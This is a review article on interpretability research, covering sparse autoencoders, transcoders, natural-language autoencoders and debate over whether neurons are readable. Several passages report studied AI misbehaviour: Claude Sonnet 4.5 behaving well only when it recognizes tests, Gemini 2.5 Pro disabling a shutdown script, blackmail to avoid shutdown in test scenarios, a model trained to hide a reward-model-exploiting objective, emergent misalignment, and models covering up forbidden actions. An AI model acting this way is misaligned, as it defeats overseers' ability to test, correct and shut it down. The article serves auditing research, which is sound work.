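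The team harshly criticized its own SAE research for spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it further would make possible. It still considered SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but recommended building a labelled dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. The post also cited, as a counterexample, a study in which SAEs did better at detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

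The leading example in the post is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. When Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a pair of contrasting prompts and steered against it, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nobody had a full account of how the model recognized tests, but this partial understanding was enough to show that the original result was unreliable.

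The 8 per cent figure may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour outside tests. The direction might contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it causes the behaviour the researchers want to measure. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here. But the post also reports that subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it commit blackmail in the test scenarios. Silence about being tested is therefore a poor sign that the intervention has worked. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news report on the audit, likewise describes an increase in misbehaviour in only some cases.

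DeepMind uses the case as evidence for simple methods, since steering with the pair of prompts worked better than steering with SAE latents. But the SAEs also helped show what had changed inside the model. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says the researchers steered with both and found that latents related to evaluation became active more often as training went on. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* treats the effects on staged temptations and on longer automated audits separately.

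Another of DeepMind's cases needed no access to the model's internals. In an experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini always complied. Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

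### Repeated disappointment and the risks of proxy tasks

In May 2025, between DeepMind's two announcements, Hendrycks and Hiscott criticized the field more broadly, arguing that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had failed to give insight into how AI systems behave. They blamed a basic assumption of the field rather than any single method, and saw SAEs as the latest in a series of techniques that had seemed promising and then disappointed. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that an "MRI for AI" might be 5 to 10 years away.

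DeepMind's team concedes much of this in its December post. It was disappointed by progress towards a complete account of how networks work, and it lists obstacles that show no sign of disappearing. SAE errors persist as dictionaries grow, and models compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. But the team argues that a complete account isn't necessary. A network seems to contain some legible structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, along with many messier rules that also matter. Researchers can use the legible part, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, without claiming to understand the rest.

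This reply answers the criticism that interpretability has been useless, but not that it has failed at its original aim. It also relies on a definition of interpretability broad enough to include steering Sonnet 4.5, which DeepMind describes as mainly a way of controlling the model through its internals rather than understanding it.

DeepMind acknowledges that judging methods by practical tasks is also risky, because a method can succeed at the proxy task and fail at the real goal. Its post gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives strategically. Explained variance had misled SAE researchers in the same way. DeepMind therefore advises researchers to keep testing on different data, look for ways a proxy could mislead them, and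 replace it when it no longer tracks the goal.

A commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work by its expected uses. DeepMind's researchers disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. They accept that some people should do it but think too many already prefer it. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a prediction that could prove the idea wrong. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic worked on the Sonnet 4.5 audit, also uses objective tasks as a final check but finds them less helpful during the research. The audit began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

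The Sonnet 4.5 result is a proxy for the harder problem of testing future models, which may be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

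## What sparse autoencoders have been used for since 2025

In the practical tests where SAEs did poorly, researchers began with a concept they had already chosen, such as harmful intent or dangerous biology. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this explains the poor results. They think SAEs can be powerful tools for discovering concepts that nobody thought to specify, even if they are weak at acting on known ones.

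### Why discovery might be different

When the concept is already known, there are good alternatives to an SAE, such as a linear probe or, for steering, a prompt. But a probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it is little help in finding out which concepts make people click on a headline. An SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts, and the researcher picks those that fit the question.

Errors in single latents also do less harm when SAEs are used to discover concepts. Once people have found a concept through a latent, they or a language model can label the texts for it directly, without the SAE. A latent for words that start with S is a faulty detector if it misses "snake", but people can still get the right concept from it.

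This check catches false suggestions but not omissions. If the SAE has no latent for the relevant concept, no later step will supply it, and the comparisons of SAEs with different seeds and sizes found many such gaps. Peng and colleagues also drew their distinction after the results were known, and one result does not fit it. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find faults in their datasets, then found the same faults with logistic regression. A fair test of the claim therefore needs to compare SAEs with another method that could have found the same thing.

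### Hypotheses from text

The best comparison of this kind comes from research by Movva and his colleagues on generating hypotheses. They started with texts that had a measured outcome, such as headlines with engagement figures. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selected the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this concept get more engagement".

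They did compare the SAE with simpler methods: selecting numbers directly from the embeddings, prompting a language model, topic models, and counts of short phrases. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is the right kind of test for the claim in *Position*, but it is not independent support, because Movva is an author of both papers.

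Other teams have used the same procedure to compare models. One team found that the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2 was better than the 7-billion version at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Movva and colleagues also applied it to the human judgments that companies use to train assistants, and found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability.

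None of these findings depends on whether the latents are faithful to the network that produced the embeddings. Whether a hypothesis about headlines is true depends on the headlines and their readers. This success therefore supports using SAEs to analyse text, but is little evidence of how well they serve their original purpose of explaining a network.

### The personas behind emergent misalignment

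Researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In one case, GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Nobody could say in advance which concept connected the wrong car advice to the bank robbery, so the researchers had to discover it.

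Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

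The most effective latent seemed to represent a toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Steering could have worked by activating a dormant pathway, but this latent also became more active in the misaligned models without any intervention. Together, the two findings are stronger evidence that the latent contributes to the misbehaviour than either is alone.

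This procedure compares latents only with one another, so it can't show that an SAE was necessary, and some evidence suggests it wasn't. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, the models sometimes named the persona in their written reasoning, for example as a "bad boy". Anyone who read that reasoning would have had the same hypothesis without an SAE. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research showing that separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction, and describes a way to extract such a direction before any misaligned model exists. It also requires any intervention of this kind to be compared with random directions.

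The finding has held up on other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while those related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Steering with single latents raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent in aligned models and brought it close to normal in misaligned ones. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the view that the personas come from ordinary training text.

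### A hidden objective

An audit is a harder test of discovery because someone has deliberately hidden the answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, that were supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

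Four human teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using SAEs among other tools. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Since the successful teams could also search the training data, their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

Later experiments used AI agents instead of human teams and tested the tools separately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

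Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version with an SAE trained only on generic data. The SAE did not reliably improve the agents' results in any configuration, although this kind of task is supposed to suit SAEs. It had latents for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, which was that the model was exploiting known faults in reward models. The lack of that concept apparently caused the failure. Searching the documents from the first training stage worked well.

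*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provided an open copy of the auditing game model, but one model is a narrow basis for comparing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provided 56 models whose hidden behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties.

### From latents to circuits

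A list of active latents does not show how the model gets from one to the next. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. Instead of rebuilding its own input, a transcoder takes in the input x of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, again as a sum of a few directions:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The team replaced all the model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

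Replacing MLPs with transcoders makes the connections between latents easy to calculate. MLP neurons lie between the latents of two ordinary SAEs, and their effect changes with the input. With transcoders, and with attention weights and normalization held at their values on a given prompt, each latent affects later ones in proportion to its strength. For example, a latent with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a later latent adds 1 to the later latent's pre-activation.

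An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects for one prompt, with the input tokens at one end and the predicted token at the other. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path carried the approximate size of the sum and another carried its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. The researchers tested this by intervening on the latents. Both mechanisms would have been hard to guess beforehand, and Peng and colleagues count both as discoveries.

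Much of the computation stays unexplained. When transcoders alone replaced the MLP layers, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of cases. To make a graph match the real model on a given prompt, the researchers add error terms for everything the transcoders miss, and these terms have no interpretation. They reported gaining a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also took the attention weights as given without explaining them, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later worked on.

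### Predicting which latents steer

Two latents in an attribution graph can look alike and have different effects. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner give an example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026. When a model answers that grass is green, the active transcoder latents include two that respond to green in computer code and promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

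The two latents have different effects because they connect to different latents. The ineffective one feeds latents that produce colour codes, while the effective one feeds latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the ineffective latent changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

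Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one:

score = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
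|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the latents it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In the first row, top activating texts, the standard way to label a latent, were barely better than guessing. This is partly because the researchers deliberately chose groups whose members looked alike. The improvement from adding connections is modest and based on ten groups, but it is consistent with the distinction Arad and colleagues drew between latents that respond to the input and latents that change the output.

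In a safety test in which a model can avoid shutdown by blackmail, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the test and refuses. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model commit blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. With so few candidates, steering with each one would be quicker than predicting from their connections which will work, so the method is useful mainly for long lists of latents.

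### One set of latents for a whole reply

Another difficulty is the number of activations to look through. An SAE with 50 active latents per token gives 25,000 activations for a 500-token reply, and many of them concern grammar or word choice. In the *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson average the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages, which leaves about 50 active latents for the same reply.

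Researchers compared ordinary and turn-averaged SAEs on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, the model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The strongest ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a larger set in two tests. In the first, it was given a list of active latents and had to pick the matching turn from ten. It was right 95 per cent of the time with ordinary latents and 74 per cent with averaged ones. In the second, it was asked which list described a turn more completely, and it chose the averaged latents 77 per cent of the time. Unlike the first test, the second has no right answer and measures how good a description looks to a reader, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Averaging should also weaken the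 signal from anything that happens in only a few tokens, such as one false statement in a long and otherwise honest reply.

### Autoencoders that write sentences

Even a short list of latents needs interpretation, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as one reason for a different design. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to reconstruct an activation, but it uses a written description instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it as follows.

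They begin with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding, inside a prompt that asks for a description. It writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h, and produces an estimate ĥ. Both copies learn to reduce the same error:

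loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because a choice of words has no gradient. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This stage alone gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

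#### What the audits found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

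They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. For each transcript they read the NLA's descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4 per cent. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. But in the blackmail test the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed, so the rates are useful for comparisons and not as absolute measurements.

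The audit for the hidden objective gives the clearest comparison with other tools. Agents with an NLA found the root cause without access to training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that searched only the first stage's documents, where plain search already did well. It did not help agents find more of the individual preferences.

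The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the invented Oxford study. When it names the study, it may be drawing on those weights as well as on the activation. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned single preferences but not reward models, which suggests that the activation affects the verbalizer's output. The source of the clue may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation represents.

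#### Does better reconstruction mean a truer description?

Explained variance misled SAE researchers, and it has some of the same weaknesses here. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while explained variance kept rising. In the later runs, the writing got worse over training. The descriptions also made false claims about the text the model had read. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history named a source that the passage never mentioned.

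Other evidence is more favourable. The descriptions recovered known facts better as training went on, although one test improved only from 83 to 86 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, so most of the information is in their ordinary meaning, not a private code. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to be used to check individual claims. The researchers trust themes more than details and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

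They also tested some descriptions by editing them and steering the model with the change. For the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", adjusted related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty", and the model became less likely to give the kind of number that its instructions rewarded. Steering in a random direction had less effect. These tests are better evidence than any reconstruction score, but the second result depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

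A deeper problem is that the verbalizer is a complete language model, so it might infer things the activation does not contain. Hewitt and Liang raised a similar concern in 2019 about powerful probes, which can work out an answer instead of reading it from the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. The verbalizer's claims about the input can be checked against the text to find an error rate. That rate may not apply to claims about what the model believes or intends, which auditors want most and can't check this way.

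The compute NLAs require also limits their use. Training one with reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes take much less compute to run, so they remain better suited to monitoring a model continuously.

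### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that this had changed substantially over the previous year. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

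Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work now requires. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers who can no longer rely on reading what a model writes need other ways to catch misbehaviour, including tools that inspect its activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team now spends much of its time investigating why.

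## Whether individual neurons can be read after all

Researchers adopted SAEs because a network's own neurons seemed too tangled to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be read directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the evidence he is disputing. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that introduced superposition with an example from the image classifier Inception v1. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and in November he and four colleagues followed it with measurements on a language model.

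### The car among the dogs

The example in *Zoom In* is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of unrelated neurons that detected dogs, and Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons. If a car adds 1 to the activation of each of four dog neurons, while any one dog strongly excites only one of them, a later neuron could recognize a car from slight activity in all four. The network would then have stored an extra feature without using an extra neuron.

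This interpretation requires a later neuron that takes the combination as input, and Cammarata now reports that there isn't one. He also says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

The journalist Gao Yunyi describes Nick Cammarata's alternative account in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). In this account, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera, including the front of a car, and pass this information to the circuits for both cars and dogs. The old label came from feature visualization, whose optimization tended to produce pictures of dogs because Inception v1's training photographs contain far more dogs than cars. Cammarata's team tested the new account by tracing gradients and switching off parts of the circuit.

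They also reinterpreted the best-known polysemantic neuron, the one that responds to cat faces and car fronts. They kept the visualization close to the activations that real images produce, and also examined which inputs make the neuron's activation most negative. On their account, it detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

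The claim about the car circuit is stronger, because anyone with the network's weights can look for a neuron that takes the combination as input. The team chose the label "V shape" after seeing the examples, and it may be too broad because V shapes are common. A good test would show the network many new V shapes that belong to neither animals nor vehicles and count how often the neuron responds.

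Even if both reinterpretations are correct, they remove two pieces of evidence for superposition without showing that it is absent. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways besides superposition that neurons can become polysemantic. One is that a network stores two features at right angles to each other but not aligned with its neurons. If the features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature has its own dimension.

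### Better tools or better networks

Cammarata acknowledges that the last layer of the original Inception v1 seemed so full of arbitrary mixtures that researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. He blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

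Retraining the original architecture still gave messy deep layers, so the improvement in this case comes at least partly from the network. AlexNet, an older classifier, fits the same pattern. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's main principal components explained more of its behaviour than its most important neurons did, and that people found the components easier to interpret.

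Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features into the same ones. To test this, Cammarata cut one early layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to Gao Yunyi, all ten were readable, and each covered more than an original neuron had. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

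This result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons is enough to cause superposition. But curves at neighbouring angles are easy to merge into one useful category. The features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues were independent, so those networks could not sensibly merge them and had to drop or overlap them instead. Both results can be right, and which is the better guide to a language model depends on how many of its concepts can be merged without losing much.

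### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata counts the two signs of a neuron's activation separately and calls each a "pole". In many recent models, the activation is the product of two numbers, with the first, the gate g, passed through SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. The neuron therefore adds a positive multiple of w in the first case and a negative multiple in the second, and the two can have different meanings.

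In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

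The change between 2023 and 2026 is hard to interpret because the models, tools and measures all changed. The new audit counts a neuron with a different job at each pole as two clean poles, but a rater judging the whole neuron would find two jobs. The samples Bricken and colleagues rated also included weak activations, which make a neuron look less coherent. Running the 2026 tools on the 2023 models, with the old scoring rules, would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

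Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He considers these topics related, so including the weak activations makes the neuron's role broader but not arbitrary. Some of its activations that had seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He treats any single score as a rough guide and says he included one because early reviewers wanted a number.

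The count also depends on whether a job is defined by what activates a neuron or by what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to two unrelated subjects, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper (a password-cracking program). In both cases it promotes the word "John". They interpreted neurons by their outputs, partly with the J-lens, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a neuron contributes to an answer, but it doesn't mean that the neuron's activity alone reveals what the text is about.

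Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related things during training, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gao Yunyi imagines a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that ends up responding to broccoli after a series of small steps through colour, shape and setting.

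With enough steps, a person can connect almost any two things, so a plausible chain written afterwards is weak evidence. Cammarata has better evidence from watching neurons grow during training, because the order in which the offshoots appear can contradict a proposed chain. Another useful check would be to ask people to write chains for random sets of inputs. If those chains looked just as convincing, describing a neuron's inputs as "related offshoots" would be no more informative than calling the neuron "polysemantic".

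### Pruning, modes and descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tests some of these claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested whether weak activations matter. On each pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Zeroing them together is the right kind of test, because thousands of weak activations could have a large combined effect even if each has almost none. But a small rise in average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. They also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which g and u are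 both negative. These activations are usually small, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. Some weak activations may therefore matter for reasoning even though they hardly affect average loss.

They then grouped each neuron's activations into modes according to which earlier neurons drove them and which later components used the neuron's output. Activations with similar connections belong to the same mode, even if the texts look different. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

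Grouping by connections avoids some arguments about whether two texts are about the same thing, but the number of modes still depends on how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate. Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline, which is needed because annotators saw patterns in the top examples for random directions in BERT about as often as for its neurons. A small number of modes is evidence for neurons as units only if random directions have more.

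Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a judge model read a description and predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. Even a description that is too broad can pass, because random text will rarely fit it.

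The simulation test is harder. Researchers switch a neuron off, which harms the model's predictions, then replace its activations with the ones the judge predicts for each token from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. An overly broad description would activate the neuron in the wrong places and should score lower. However, the result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's effect comes from the top 3 per cent of its activations and the bottom 3 per cent, which are strongly negative.

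The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They therefore helped predict something new, a test seldom applied to labels based on top examples. But the test still concerns extreme activations, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extremes need not reveal how it behaves between them.

### Objections from other researchers

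inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who wants to explain one prediction has to deal with the number.

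The 92.2 per cent figure also leaves out a shared expert that is active on every token and that Goodfire did not prune. If it is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough, so the model is still sparse by this measure.

The router may account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends an expert mostly medical text, that expert's neurons will look specialized in medicine even if they would also respond to other subjects. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. The 90 per cent estimate is also still untested.

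Another objection is that readability depends on the text researchers examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

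This is the most important gap in the evidence, because two earlier failures had the same cause. BERT's neurons changed their apparent meaning from one dataset to another, and the simplified models that Friedman and colleagues studied matched the originals until the data changed. A model without its weak activations is also a simplified model. Searching 10 billion tokens makes researchers less likely to miss a common second meaning, but safety researchers most need a description to hold for jailbreaks and other unusual prompts.

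Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and helped build the Gemma Scope SAEs, thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

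Hilton's objection can be true even if Cammarata's percentages are right, because knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

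### Consequences for sparse autoencoders

If Cammarata is right, neurons are a strong alternative to SAEs within MLP layers. Using them doesn't require training a second network, so there is no reconstruction error and no dependence on that network's random seed. Gao Yunyi reports that SAE latents also respond to a range of inputs several times as broad as neurons do, the opposite of what the designers of SAEs intended.

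Many SAEs, however, are trained on the residual stream, which can be hard to read even when individual neurons are readable. Suppose three neurons each detect only one colour and write their results into the same two numbers, along directions 120 degrees apart. The two numbers then contain three overlapping features, and someone who sees only those numbers still needs something like an SAE to separate them.

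If he is wrong and most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, the original reason for using SAEs still holds. SAEs would also keep the problems found in the tests with spelling, random seeds and harmful requests, because those tests did not depend on neurons being readable.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that no single tool will be best for every part of a model. He thinks MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need one kind of decomposition for the residual stream and another for attention.

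If individual neurons can be read, they become a baseline that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to beat. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons selected without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, the kind of discovery that SAE researchers now regard as their method's main strength.
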